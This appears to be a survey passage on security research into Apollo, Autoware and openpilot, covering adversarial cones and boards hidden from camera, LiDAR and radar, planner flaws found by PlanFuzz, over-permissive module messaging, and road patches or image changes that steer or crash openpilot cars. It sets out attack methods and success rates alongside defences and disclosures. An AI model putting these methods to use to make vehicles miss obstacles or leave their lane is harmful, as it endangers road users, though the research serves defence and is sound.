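The researchers also ran physical tests and a full driving simulation. The table shows these alongside the digital test of the cone.

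| Test | Software | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into 100 recorded scenes | Apollo 5.5 camera and LiDAR networks | Detected in all 100 | Missed by both in all 100 |
| Full-size printed cube, LiDAR on a real car | Apollo 2.5 LiDAR network | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature printed cone on a paper road | Apollo 5.5 camera and LiDAR networks | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
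| Simulated drive at 30 km/h | Apollo 5.0 | No collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The simulation is the strongest evidence of a system-level effect, because Apollo was driving the simulated car and hit the cone in all 100 runs. However, every run used the same road and cone, with small variations in timing and trajectory, so the results don't show how often the attack would work on other roads.

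The physical evidence is weaker, particularly for the camera. The researchers had a test car early in the project but later lost access to it, and their paper gives full-size results only for the LiDAR. The project page for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* reports that the camera also missed the same object, but gives no frame counts. The miniature test used both sensors, with a phone camera and a cone less than a sixth of full size. Nobody tested a full-size object against a real car that was driving itself.

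Hitting an ordinary traffic cone would do little damage, so the researchers assume that the attacker has made the cone heavy or is using it to hide another hazard. Someone could also put a rock in the road, but that would endanger human drivers as well. The researchers were interested in objects that people can see but the software misses. In a survey of 105 people, about 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the normal one.

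### How much access to the networks helped

The MSF-ADV study includes one of the clearer measurements of what an attacker gains from published weights. Cao, Wang and colleagues repeated the cone attack with a genetic algorithm, which generates many shapes and keeps the best without using gradients. The genetic algorithm hid the cone in 9% of scenes, compared with 100% for MSF-ADV, even though it tried twice as many shapes. MSF-ADV made as much progress in 133 attempts as the genetic algorithm made in 2,000.

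By that measure, gradients made the search about 15 times more efficient. That is well above the factor of 3 to 5 that Anderson quoted for how much harder it is to find flaws without source code, although the two figures measure different things. The genetic algorithm could run Apollo's networks and read their scores, an advantage many outsiders would lack. But it ran for only about four hours per attack, and the researchers thought it would do better with more time.

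An attacker without the target's weights could design an object using other networks and rely on it working on the target too. In the study, objects designed for one of the four combinations of camera and LiDAR networks worked on the others about 75% of the time. That figure probably overstates an outsider's chances, because most pairs of combinations shared a camera or LiDAR network, and both LiDAR networks came from Apollo. It was unclear whether the objects would work on a commercial car with different networks.

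The earlier LiDAR-Adv results showed a much smaller benefit from gradients, with 71% with them against 62% without for the 50 cm object. Hiding an object from one LiDAR network is easier, and random changes may often be enough. Having the weights seems to help more when an attack has to satisfy several conditions at once, but this is tentative because it rests on only two studies, which used different objects and software.

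### Six defences and 31 companies

The researchers tried six existing defences. Four process the sensor data before it reaches the networks, for example by compressing the image or smoothing out small details. The best was median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. It reduced the success rate of the cone attack on Apollo 5.5 from 100% to 66% without making the software worse at detecting normal cones.

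The two other defences involved retraining. Adding altered objects to the training data reduced the attack's success rate for benches to 69%. A form of adversarial training, which generates new attacks during training, reduced it only to 95%, possibly because the researchers had to simplify the method to save computing time. They could retrain only the camera network from Autoware.AI, because Baidu had not released Apollo's training data. Outsiders could therefore use Apollo's networks to compute an attack but could not properly test whether retraining them would stop it.

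Even 66% is probably too favourable to the defence, because the researchers did not redesign their attack to get round the smoothing, and others had already shown that adaptive attacks could defeat this kind of processing. The researchers also suggested adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in different positions, which they expected to make an attack harder but not impossible.

The researchers informed 31 companies that were developing or testing automated vehicles. According to their conference poster, 17 had replied by 25 April 2021. By 18 May, 19 had replied, and according to the project page, most were investigating whether the attack affected them. UC Irvine's *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that all 19 were investigating. Some companies had also met the researchers.

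None of these accounts names the companies or documents a fix in Apollo. Baidu almost certainly knew about the problem, since one of the authors worked at Baidu Research. But a learned error like this one has no simple patch, and a company could investigate it thoroughly without finding a good fix. The researchers released their code and data, which few teams in this field do, so Baidu and others could test any defence against the original attack.

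### Adding radar

The 2021 study left out radar because its researchers found ten recent fusion designs, none of which used it. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), mainly from the University at Buffalo, attacked camera, LiDAR and radar together. They aimed to hide a stationary car from an automated car approaching from behind.

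Smooth metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, so a tilted metal surface can send some of them away from the radar. If the remaining echo falls below the detection threshold, the software treats it as noise. The researchers combined a metal surface with a coloured pattern that misleads the camera network, and placed the object where it also disrupts the LiDAR data. In most of their tests, drones held two such boards near the stationary car. In another test, the researchers disguised the boards as advertising on the car itself.

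The researchers drove a Lincoln sedan with all three sensors towards the stationary car, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. Without the attack, each sensor's software detected the car in at least 97% of frames. With the attack, the LiDAR software detected the car in 4% of frames, the camera software in 7%, and the radar software in none. All three missed the car in 90% of frames.

The remaining 10% came too late to help much. The software never detected the car at more than 15 metres, and between 10 and 5 metres it did so in only 24% of frames. Apollo and Autoware normally require several detections within a short period before they treat an object as real, so a few isolated ones may have no effect. When the researchers fed their results into Apollo's planning software, it planned a path that led to a collision in both test locations. Without the attack, it stopped eight metres short.

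The researchers tested a perception system they had assembled themselves, not Apollo as a whole. They built it from a standard radar method and two networks, YOLO-v3 and PointPillars, which they say Apollo and Autoware use. PointPillars is a different LiDAR network from the ones in the 2021 study. The earlier success rates therefore apply only to Apollo 2.5 and 5.5 and do not show how a current version would perform.

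The Buffalo study suggests that radar is useful against attacks that don't target it. On 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the three-sensor attack succeeded 94% of the time. An earlier attack, which placed a printed object on a car's roof, never succeeded because the radar still detected the car. For this comparison, the researchers counted the car as detected if any sensor reported it.

If a vehicle followed that rule on the road and braked whenever one sensor reported an obstacle, attackers would find it harder to hide an object from the vehicle but easier to stop it with false LiDAR points like those in the 2019 attack. Requiring two sensors to agree has the opposite effect, so developers have to balance the two risks.

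The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole perception system, which they considered realistic partly because open-source driving platforms exist. Kaiser (2024), in *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars*, reports that they thought members of the public were unlikely to know a victim's radar system this well, and that they did not take the work to mean existing automated vehicles were unsafe. For an open stack, much of this information is public, apart from a particular vehicle's sensors and settings. Zhu and colleagues proposed training networks to depend less on the locations that their attack exploits, but in September 2024 they were still looking for a definite solution.

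### Fusion that depends on one sensor

An attacker may not need to defeat every sensor. Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly each sensor influenced the final result in seven fusion systems. In Weighted Box Fusion, which combines finished detections, LiDAR had 37% of the influence, the camera 35% and radar 28%. Systems that combined the data earlier tended to rely on one sensor. LiDAR had 81% of the influence in BEVFusion, which pairs it with a camera, and radar had 99% in RRPN, which also uses a camera.

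*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR fusion networks through the camera alone. The versions of Apollo in the 2021 study kept their camera and LiDAR networks separate, so this result does not apply to them directly. It does matter for developers considering replacing written fusion rules with a single learned network. Such a network might be more accurate but lose some of the protection that a second sensor is supposed to provide, and it is harder to inspect than written rules.

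*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception published between 2019 and 2025. It found no defences that account for consistency between sensors. Only a few of the studies examined fusion, and real-world testing was limited. The authors also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create false objects, but did not test it on a vehicle.

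The combination of cameras and radar had received even less attention. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is, its authors believe, the first systematic study of it, covering five fusion algorithms, eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. They recommend including attacks in training. They altered recordings from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, and measured errors in detecting objects and estimating distance, so the results do not show how often a car would crash.

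## Apollo and Autoware: flaws found in planning, control and messaging code

A self-driving car can detect every object correctly and still make a bad driving decision. In Apollo and Autoware, ordinary program code makes most driving decisions. Researchers can run that code on its own, feed it invented traffic and record the values it compares.

### Cardboard boxes beside an empty lane

Planning in both stacks has three layers. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning decides whether to cruise, stop or change lanes, and local planning turns that decision into an exact path. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the behavioural layer was so cautious that an attacker could make a car stop, or give up a manoeuvre, just by placing harmless-looking objects nearby. They expected to find such flaws because a fatal crash does a company far more harm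 than a car that waits too long.

Apollo 5.0 had a flaw in the code that checks whether a lane is wide enough to drive in. The code starts with the lane's full width and moves each edge inwards where there is an obstacle, so that the car always stays 0.4 metres away from it. If the remaining width is less than the car's width (2.11 metres by default), the planner treats the lane as blocked.

Suppose the lane is 2.7 metres wide, the minimum in American cities, and a cardboard box stands just outside it on each side. The planner calculates 2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres. That is less than 2.11 metres, so the car stops even though the lane is empty. On a single-lane road, it has no other way forward and stays there permanently.

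By the same calculation, a 3-metre lane leaves 2.2 metres and Apollo drives on, so the flaw affects Apollo only in narrow lanes. Autoware's planner keeps 1.2 metres from obstacles and can make the same mistake in lanes up to 4.35 metres wide, including ordinary highway lanes.

In a simulation of the complete Autoware stack, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also marked out a lane in a car park and drove a Lincoln along it by hand, past a box and a trash can. When they ran the recorded LiDAR data through Autoware, the planner produced a stop decision in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, though Autoware was not driving the car.

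### How PlanFuzz searches for wrong decisions

Fuzzers usually detect failures by looking for software crashes, but here the program runs normally and makes a bad decision. A fuzzer also can't count every stop as a failure, because stopping is often correct, for example when a box is in the lane.

Wan and colleagues solved this with planning invariants. A planning invariant is a rule that certain changes to a scene should not alter the planner's decision. It specifies a driving situation, the objects that a tester may add, and what the car should still do. For a car following a lane, one such rule is:

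if every added object is stationary and off the road, keep driving.

An object counts as off the road if the sideways distance from every point on its outline to the centre of the nearest lane is more than half that lane's width. Pedestrians must also not be heading towards the lane. Other vehicles may follow the car or drive in lanes it does not need.

The researchers used common driving norms to write invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, intersections and parking. Most people would agree that a car shouldn't stop for a box on the verge. The rules for pedestrians are more debatable, because a careful human might also slow down for someone standing beside a crosswalk.

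The PlanFuzz tool adds objects at random and then improves on the most promising scenes. Promising scenes are hard to identify because the planner usually makes the same decision until it goes wrong, so PlanFuzz uses values inside the planner's code. A researcher first marks the lines where the planner decides to stop, which took less than an hour. The tool then traces every condition that affects whether the program reaches those lines and records the values each condition compares.

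In the Apollo example, the last condition compares the remaining width with 2.11 metres. An empty 2.7-metre lane is 0.59 metres too wide to cause a false stop. A box 20 cm outside the left edge reduces the excess to 0.39 metres, and moving the box up to the edge reduces it to 0.19 metres. The car drives on in all three cases, but each change brings the search closer to a false stop. Adding a second box at the right edge then makes the car stop.

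The extended version of *Too Afraid to Drive* gives the full formula for this distance. For a condition that directly controls the stop decision, the contribution is

steps to the decision × share of wrong branches × (smallest difference in this run ÷ largest difference so far)

The "share of wrong branches" is how often the program took the branch leading away from the stop. If the program never reached the condition, the last two factors together count as 1. PlanFuzz adds up the contributions, giving less weight to conditions that affect the decision only by changing data, and keeps the scenes with the lowest totals.

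PlanFuzz passes objects to the planner as a list of positions, sizes and speeds, so perception errors cannot affect the result. If a new object breaks the invariant, the tool moves it to a permitted place.

With this method, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw. With random search instead of the distance, it took 208 seconds, 4.5 times as long. That falls within the range Anderson quoted for searching without source code. But one difficult flaw, the box example in Apollo, accounts for much of the gap. Without it, random search took about 2.4 times as long.

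The random search, which still had the invariants and could run the planner directly, found all nine flaws within a day. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither the invariants nor the distance found none. So the largest gain came from having a good definition of failure and a planner to test against it, while reading the values inside the code mainly saved time.

### Nine flaws and their causes

The researchers tested the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14 and found nine previously unknown flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination by blocking lane changes, and one could cause an emergency stop.

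| What the car is doing | What is nearby | Why the planner gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Following a narrow lane (Apollo) | Objects just outside the lane | The 0.4-metre margin leaves too little width |
| Following a lane (Autoware) | Objects outside the lane | The 1.2-metre margin leaves too little width |
| Following a lane | Vehicles in other lanes | The margin around their expected paths is too large |
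| Changing lanes (Apollo) | A car following behind | The planner thinks it occupies the target lane |
| Passing a stopped vehicle (Apollo) | An object in front of that vehicle | The planner mistakes the two for a traffic queue |
| Passing a stopped vehicle (Apollo) | Objects off the road | A coding mistake makes the view seem blocked |
| Approaching a crosswalk (Apollo) | A pedestrian standing off the road | The distance threshold is too large |
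| Approaching a crosswalk (Apollo) | A pedestrian walking off the road | The check for a possible collision is too cautious |
| Waiting at a four-way stop (Apollo) | Parked bicycles | The planner treats them as traffic that arrived first |

Only the blocked-view flaw looks like a programming mistake. Before Apollo moves into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle, it checks whether any obstacle hides too much of the road. It sweeps an imaginary beam across the scene and records the angles at which the beam first touches and then leaves each obstacle. The code sets a flag when it finds the first edge but never resets it for the next obstacle. It then combines an edge of one object with a meaningless angle for another, so two small boxes can seem to block most of the view. Resetting the flag and the angles for each obstacle should fix this.

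The other eight flaws are harder to fix because the caution may be justified. In the 2.7-metre lane, the car would fit between the boxes with about 30 cm on each side. That gap may be enough at walking pace but not at 50 km/h. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at lower speeds, but they did not design one because the right value also depends on the vehicle and the road.

The researchers do not report any reply or fix from Baidu or the Autoware Foundation. The flaws they found in Apollo 5.0 were also in 6.0, the latest version at the time.

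These flaws can also cause trouble without an attacker. Co-author Qi Alfred Chen told UC Irvine (2022) that a car cannot distinguish an object left by the road deliberately from one left by accident. The researchers cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed that it had detected its surroundings correctly, so they think a planning flaw was the likely cause. An attacker could choose a worse place for the car to stop, such as in front of a fire station. But companies already have a commercial reason to fix flaws that leave their cars stranded.

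A later planner test, *SafePlanner* (2026), recorded 520 hazardous behaviours. The researchers grouped these into 156 distinct cases and then traced them to 15 root causes, so the same results could be reported as 520 problems or 15. They fixed several, which confirmed their analysis of the causes but does not show that the planner's developers adopted the fixes. The tests covered 63% of the planner's decision branches, and the rest may contain other flaws.

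### When the car does not follow its plan

Apollo uses a model predictive controller to make the car follow its planned trajectory. The controller uses a simplified model of the car to predict the effect of possible steering and acceleration commands over the next moments. It picks the best sequence, carries out the first command, and then repeats the calculation from the car's new position.

In *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Jing (2025) argued that safety researchers had overlooked this stage. Jing measured tracking error and smoothness, which a test for collisions can miss. Tracking error is the difference between the planned and actual position, speed, acceleration and heading. Smoothness shows whether the commands change abruptly.

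Apollo handled some basic manoeuvres badly. In a sharp left turn, the car clearly strayed from its planned path. In a sharp right turn, its acceleration at one point jumped to more than 500 times the average.

Jing then added these measures to the score that guides a fuzzer and limited where the fuzzer could place other vehicles. After 100 rounds, this version found 46 violations, compared with 3 for an earlier tool, DriveFuzz. Part of that difference may arise because the tools check for different problems, and poor tracking and jerky driving are more common than crashes.

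The tests uncovered 14 new bugs, which Jing says Apollo's developers acknowledged and addressed. This is the best outcome reported among the Apollo studies discussed so far, but the account comes from the researcher, not Baidu, and "addressed" could mean anything from a complete repair to a changed setting. Jing studied the controller as a safety problem, so the bugs are weaker evidence about attacks than the PlanFuzz results.

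### Modules with more permission than they need

PlanFuzz assumes an attacker outside the car. *AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) examines how much damage an attacker could do after taking over one module.

Apollo's modules exchange information by publishing and subscribing to messages. A message can contain dozens of fields, such as position, speed and time. Security tools for ROS can control which modules may send or receive a message, but they do not distinguish between its fields. A module may therefore receive fields it never uses, or have permission to change a field it only needs to copy from one message to another.

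For example, a small program in Apollo's satellite positioning driver copies the car's position into a message that perception uses to place obstacles on the map. An attacker who controls this program can shift the obstacles on the map by changing the position. In a simulation based on recorded traffic, this made a vehicle directly ahead appear to be in another lane, and Apollo drove into it. A compromised program in the LiDAR driver could misstate the size of the point cloud, causing perception to detect no obstacles. The researchers also identified a privacy problem in Apollo, which sent the vehicle's identification number to several modules that didn't use it.

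AVGuardian uses static analysis to work out what permissions each module needs. It traces every field of an incoming message along all the paths the program could take. If the module never uses a field in a calculation, it doesn't need to receive that field. If an outgoing field is always an exact copy of an incoming one, the module doesn't need permission to change it.

Some of a program's behaviour is decided only when it runs. Messages can arrive in different orders, and the same line of code may call different functions depending on the vehicle's equipment. So AVGuardian allows for every order and every function that could apply. This can leave a module with a permission it doesn't need, but that is safer than removing one it does need, which might stop the car from working.

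The researchers checked the results by running Apollo with recorded and randomly altered messages and inspecting the remaining fields by hand. AVGuardian had not flagged any necessary permissions, but it had missed three unnecessary ones.

In Apollo 5.0, modules did not use 520 (69%) of the 749 message fields they received. Of the 203 fields they published, 61 (30%) were unchanged copies. The researchers found serious security or privacy implications in only nine of these 581 cases. They found similar excess permissions in Autoware but did not run the full analysis on it.

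All the attacks assume that the attacker already controls a module. Hong and colleagues did not break into one, but argued that an attacker plausibly could, because Apollo's public repository contained fixes for memory errors and similar mistakes in its sensor drivers. Such errors can let an attacker run their own code, but the researchers did not show that any of these errors could.

Apollo's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under that assumption. They said the excess permissions probably arose because they had given everyone the same permissive set of messages to encourage outside contributions. Unusually, openness helped create this weakness as well as helping people find it. The case also counts against the common belief that open projects start with better code.

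The researchers built a defence into ROS that needs no changes to the driving modules. Before delivering a message, ROS blanks out any field the recipient doesn't need. If a module should only copy a field, the original sender adds a digital signature so that the final recipient can detect any change. The defence increased the average time for a driving decision from 110 to 118 milliseconds, and a car at 72 km/h travels 16 cm in those extra 8 milliseconds.

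The defence cannot stop a compromised module from falsifying data that it legitimately produces. Baidu would also have to adapt the defence to CyberRT. Hong and colleagues do not report that Baidu adopted it or removed the excess permissions another way.

### Why these flaws are easier to repair than perception errors

Developers can trace each flaw in Apollo's planner to particular lines of code, change them and rerun the same test. *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects in autonomous driving* (Wan, 2025) describes a tool that automates the search for the cause and saves more than 98.5% of the manual work. By contrast, the best defence researchers tried against the altered traffic cone failed to stop most of the attacks.

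The difference is smaller for the planner's overcautious rules. Anyone can find the 0.4-metre margin and change it, but a smaller margin could turn an unnecessary stop into a collision. Developers would need to test the new value in many situations where the old one kept the car safe. They can still predict the change's effect in each one, which is much harder with a retrained network.

A better default in Autoware may also not reach a company that has chosen its own settings. In *CES Community Demo #2* (2025), the Autoware Foundation credits a tool from outside researchers at UC Irvine with making configuration more reliable and speeding up development, although it does not connect the tool with the PlanFuzz flaws.

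This advantage lasts only while planners consist of written rules. In 2022, Wan and colleagues considered learned planners experimental and difficult to debug. They thought PlanFuzz could be adapted to search a learned planner for bad decisions by using its gradients, as the perception attacks do. But a developer who found a bad decision would have no margin to adjust or flag to reset. openpilot's driving policy is already learned.

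## openpilot: a road patch that steers a consumer car

Private owners fit openpilot to their own cars, so a flaw in it can affect cars already on public roads, whose drivers are supposed to be watching. Two groups of researchers have worked out how an attacker could make a car running openpilot leave its lane or hit the car ahead. Both groups tested versions that comma has since replaced.

### Why one bad camera image is not enough

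Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tried to steer a car out of its lane with a dirty-looking patch on the road. They chose openpilot because it was the only lane-centring system on the market with published source code. In their main target, version 0.7.0 from December 2019, a neural network found the lane lines in the camera image. Ordinary code drew a path midway between them and calculated the steering angle needed to follow it. The software then turned the steering towards that angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second.

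The limit in the last step protects the car from a single bad image. If an attack makes the software command a 90-degree turn, the steering can change by only 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives a twentieth of a second later. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. To push the car out of its lane, the attack must succeed on consecutive images.

But once the pattern makes the car steer right, the camera sees the road from further right and at a different angle, so a pattern computed for the original view may stop working. The attacker can't simply record the drive in advance, because the car's route depends on the pattern. Computing a pattern can take thousands of rounds of small changes, so driving the road again for each round is impractical.

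The researchers solved this with a single ordinary recording of the road. Their program converts an image to a view from above, inserts the patch, converts it back and runs openpilot on the result to get a steering angle. It then calculates the car's new position with a simple motion model, shifts and rotates the next recorded image to match that position, and repeats the process until the recording ends. The resulting images approximate what the camera would have seen with the patch on the road.

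To improve the pattern, the program needs a gradient, as in the attacks on Apollo's perception. The code that turned the path into a steering angle didn't provide a usable one. The researchers therefore worked on the path, which the steering code would follow anyway, and looked for the pattern with the highest value of

bend of the path, added up over all images − w × visibility of the pattern

where w sets how much the visibility counts. They allowed only grey marks that resembled dirt, kept them darker than the lane lines, and left the real lane lines in place.

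They compared this method with two simpler ones. One computed a pattern from a single image, allowing for different positions and angles but not for the car's response. The other tried every straight white line that would fit in the same area and kept the best. Researchers at Tencent had earlier misled a Tesla with white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. The table shows how often each method pushed the simulated car out of its lane.

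| Length of the patch | Pattern that allows for the car's response | Pattern from a single image | Best false lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.8% |

The single-image method also used the network's weights, so the weights alone don't explain the difference. The better method also required running the steering code, and openpilot's public repository contains both the code and the weights.

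### Leaving the lane before the driver can react

To allow for a driver taking over, Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. A Toyota RAV4 centred in its lane has 0.735 metres to spare on each side on a typical American highway and 0.285 metres on a narrow local road.

The 2.5-second reaction time comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to notice a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act on it. Other official guides use 3 seconds, and the researchers chose the lowest figure to avoid overstating how well their attack works.

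The main test used 40 ten-second clips from comma's public driving recordings, half from highways and half from local roads. The researchers attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, which made 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios with the faintest pattern and in all of them with two patterns that were easier to see. The car took about 0.9 seconds on average to reach the edge of the lane.

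The researchers concluded that even a fully attentive driver would usually be too late. That is plausible, but the test did not include a driver, and the 2.5-second figure is for braking at a hazard, not for correcting the steering. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* gives a best-case response time of a fraction of a second, but tens of seconds in some complex situations. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the car pull and correct it at once, while one who has come to trust the system may need far longer than 2.5 seconds. In one simulator study that Sato and colleagues cite, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

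A driver might also take over because the patch looks suspicious. The researchers showed 100 people a series of still images of a car approaching the patch and asked when they would take over. Fewer than 25% said they would take over before the most visible pattern took effect. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same as for a plain, clean patch. The survey included only people who were happy to leave the system on when there was no patch, so it excluded more cautious drivers.

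### From recordings to a real car

The 80 scenarios used real recordings, but the patch and the car's movements were computed. The researchers checked other parts of the attack separately.

The researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed a real openpilot camera device at them. Their program had predicted a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the device produced 24.5 degrees. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The attack also worked in 12 lighting conditions, from sunset to an overcast midday. These results show that a printed pattern can change the real device's steering output, at least when the camera is stationary.

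In a driving simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 controlled the car from 18 starting positions on each of two roads. The car hit a concrete barrier in every highway run and an oncoming truck in every run on the local road. The patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest one in the main test.

Finally, the researchers drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot at 45 km/h along a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed a recording of the attack from the simulator into the software immediately after the lane-detection step, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

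In the Camry test, Toyota's automatic emergency braking never activated. The car's collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had corrupted.

Each step of the attack worked when the researchers tested it, but nobody drove a real car over a real patch. They had no access to a private test track, and openpilot would not engage on the Camry below 45 km/h.

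### Filters, maps and new networks

Sato and colleagues tried five defences that process the camera image before it reaches the network, including compression, added noise and blurring. All five could reduce the attack's success rate, but only at settings that also made the car leave its lane on normal roads. At settings that didn't disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The researchers thought such filters worked better against changes too small for people to see than against visible dirt.

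A second source of lane information could help. LiDAR can detect painted lines by their reflections, but it was too expensive for most privately owned cars. A detailed map would show where the lane should be, but somebody would have to keep it up to date. An error in the car's estimate of its position could also look like an attack. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) used the road patch to test another kind of defence. It starts from the observation that such attacks usually cause abnormal perception output, which then affects every later stage of the system.

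Replacing the lane-detection network would give only limited protection. The researchers tested three openpilot networks with very different designs, and patches computed for each network succeeded against it at least 90% of the time. A patch computed for one network worked on another 63% of the time on average. An update might therefore disable about a third of the patches already on the road, but an attacker could download the new weights and compute another patch.

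comma has since changed more than the network. In openpilot 0.11, the driving policy doesn't use the lane lines at all, so an attack that works by bending them would need a new design. That might not be difficult. Sato and colleagues had to work on the path because openpilot calculated its steering angle in separate code. Earlier attacks on networks that produce the steering angle themselves could aim at it directly. Neither of the two studies tested a version with the new design.

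The researchers told 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems about the attack. According to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, ten replied and began investigating. The university does not report any fixes or name the ten, so it is unclear whether comma was among them.

### Making the car ahead seem further away

openpilot's cruise control estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead and adjusts its own speed to match. An earlier attack on such a system needed a large, conspicuous patch on the back of a truck. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, changed the camera images inside the device instead. Their attacker has already got malicious software onto the device, for example through a corrupted update, or has found another way to alter the images before they reach the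 network. That is a much stronger assumption than being able to put something on a road.

The attack starts when the car is close behind another one and moving faster, because a mistake would then be dangerous. It slightly changes the part of the image that shows the car ahead, so that the network overestimates the distance. A new image arrives every 50 milliseconds, too soon to compute a pattern of changes from scratch, so the program moves and resizes the previous pattern and continues from there. It also keeps the changes small enough for openpilot's Kalman filter to treat them as ordinary noise.

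The researchers ran openpilot 0.8.9 in a simulator, with the car approaching a slower one at 97 km/h. Without safeguards, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Timing mattered as much as the pattern, since the same kind of pattern applied at random times caused a collision in 3.5% of runs, and random changes applied at the right times caused a collision in 0.7%.

They then added a simulated driver, a copy of the panda's checks on outgoing commands, and automatic emergency braking. The attack's success rate was still 82.6% when the emergency braking was off or received the same altered images. It fell to 48.7% when the emergency braking had its own camera. In that case the brakes came on in every run, but often too late.

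These figures probably underestimate an attentive human. The simulated driver noticed problems immediately but always took 2.5 seconds to act. It responded to signs such as a gap of less than a car's length, by which time most people would already have braked. It could also spot the altered pixels on the device's screen, and a simulated driver sensitive enough to notice an average change of 0.5% prevented every collision, but real drivers should be watching the road.

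On a real Lexus with a comma device, the altered images made the network overestimate the distance by 15 to 16 metres on average. The researchers also built a dummy car from plastic pipe, with a photograph of a car's rear on the back, and moved it with two small robots. openpilot followed it safely under normal conditions but ran into it during the attack. The emergency system gave a warning 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact.

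Four image filters failed here too, and combining the camera with radar reduced the errors but did not prevent the collisions. Zhou and colleagues disclosed the attack to comma but don't mention a reply in their ethics statement.

### What the panda can and cannot stop

comma assumes that the driving network will sometimes be wrong. Its safety page, *Safety*, sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by braking or pressing the cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. A camera also watches the driver and triggers an alert if they seem distracted.

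The panda, the microcontroller between the device and the car, enforces both requirements. According to comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda passes on control commands only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and it stops passing them on as soon as the driver touches the brake. It also limits how openpilot can use the steering and speed commands that the manufacturer built into the car. comma argues that this part of the system's safety doesn't depend on the neural network or anything else running on the main device.

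This is a good defence against some attacks. If malicious software on the main device sent a command to swerve violently, or to keep steering after the driver had braked, the panda would block it. The panda's code is short and consists of written rules, so outsiders can check it in a way that they can't check the network. Zhou and colleagues could put a faithful copy of its checks in their simulator because comma publishes them.

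The road patch works within comma's steering limits, which allow the car to move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. An attacker needs to move it only 0.735 metres on a highway and less than a third of a metre on a narrow local road. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would be too late, although comma considers movement within these limits slow enough for a driver to react safely. Much stricter limits would probably interfere with the steering openpilot needs for bends.

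The cruise-control attack exposes a different weakness in the panda's checks, which can limit commands but cannot make the car brake. In one simulated scenario, the car was travelling at 97 km/h and the one ahead at 56 km/h. Over 2.5 seconds, the distance between them would shrink by 28 metres if openpilot merely kept its speed, and by another 6 metres if it accelerated at 2 m/s², the maximum the checks allow. Most of the danger therefore comes from failing to slow down.

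comma's answer is that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system, because the driver remains responsible for braking. That makes sense as a rule for engineers, who can't promise that the system will always act. But it transfers the whole risk of a missed obstacle to the driver's attention. The crashes that NHTSA is investigating, in which cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles, are of a kind that the panda can't prevent, whatever caused them.

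Zhou and colleagues also tested changing the speed commands directly. Without emergency braking, this caused collisions in 81.9% of runs, about as many as changing the images. Emergency braking that shared openpilot's camera cut the rate to 20.3%, because changing the commands didn't affect the braking system. Altered images misled that system too, and the cars still collided in 82.6% of runs. A separate camera for emergency braking would therefore be more useful than stricter limits in the panda, at least against altered images.

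Driver monitoring is less well protected than the limits on commands. It runs as part of openpilot's main software, so an attacker who controlled the main device could presumably switch it off. The makers of a fork can also switch it off, though comma's rules tell them not to weaken the monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. A fork that changes the safety code has to pass the full set of safety tests and can't use the openpilot name. comma can ban forks and their users from its servers, but the licence lets them keep using the code.

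### Reporting a flaw to comma

People who find a vulnerability can report it to comma by email. A copy of the reporting policy survives in the *Security Policy* of dragonpilot, an openpilot fork that its owner archived in February 2024. The policy gives two comma addresses and doesn't mention a reward, though comma does pay outside programmers bounties for development work.

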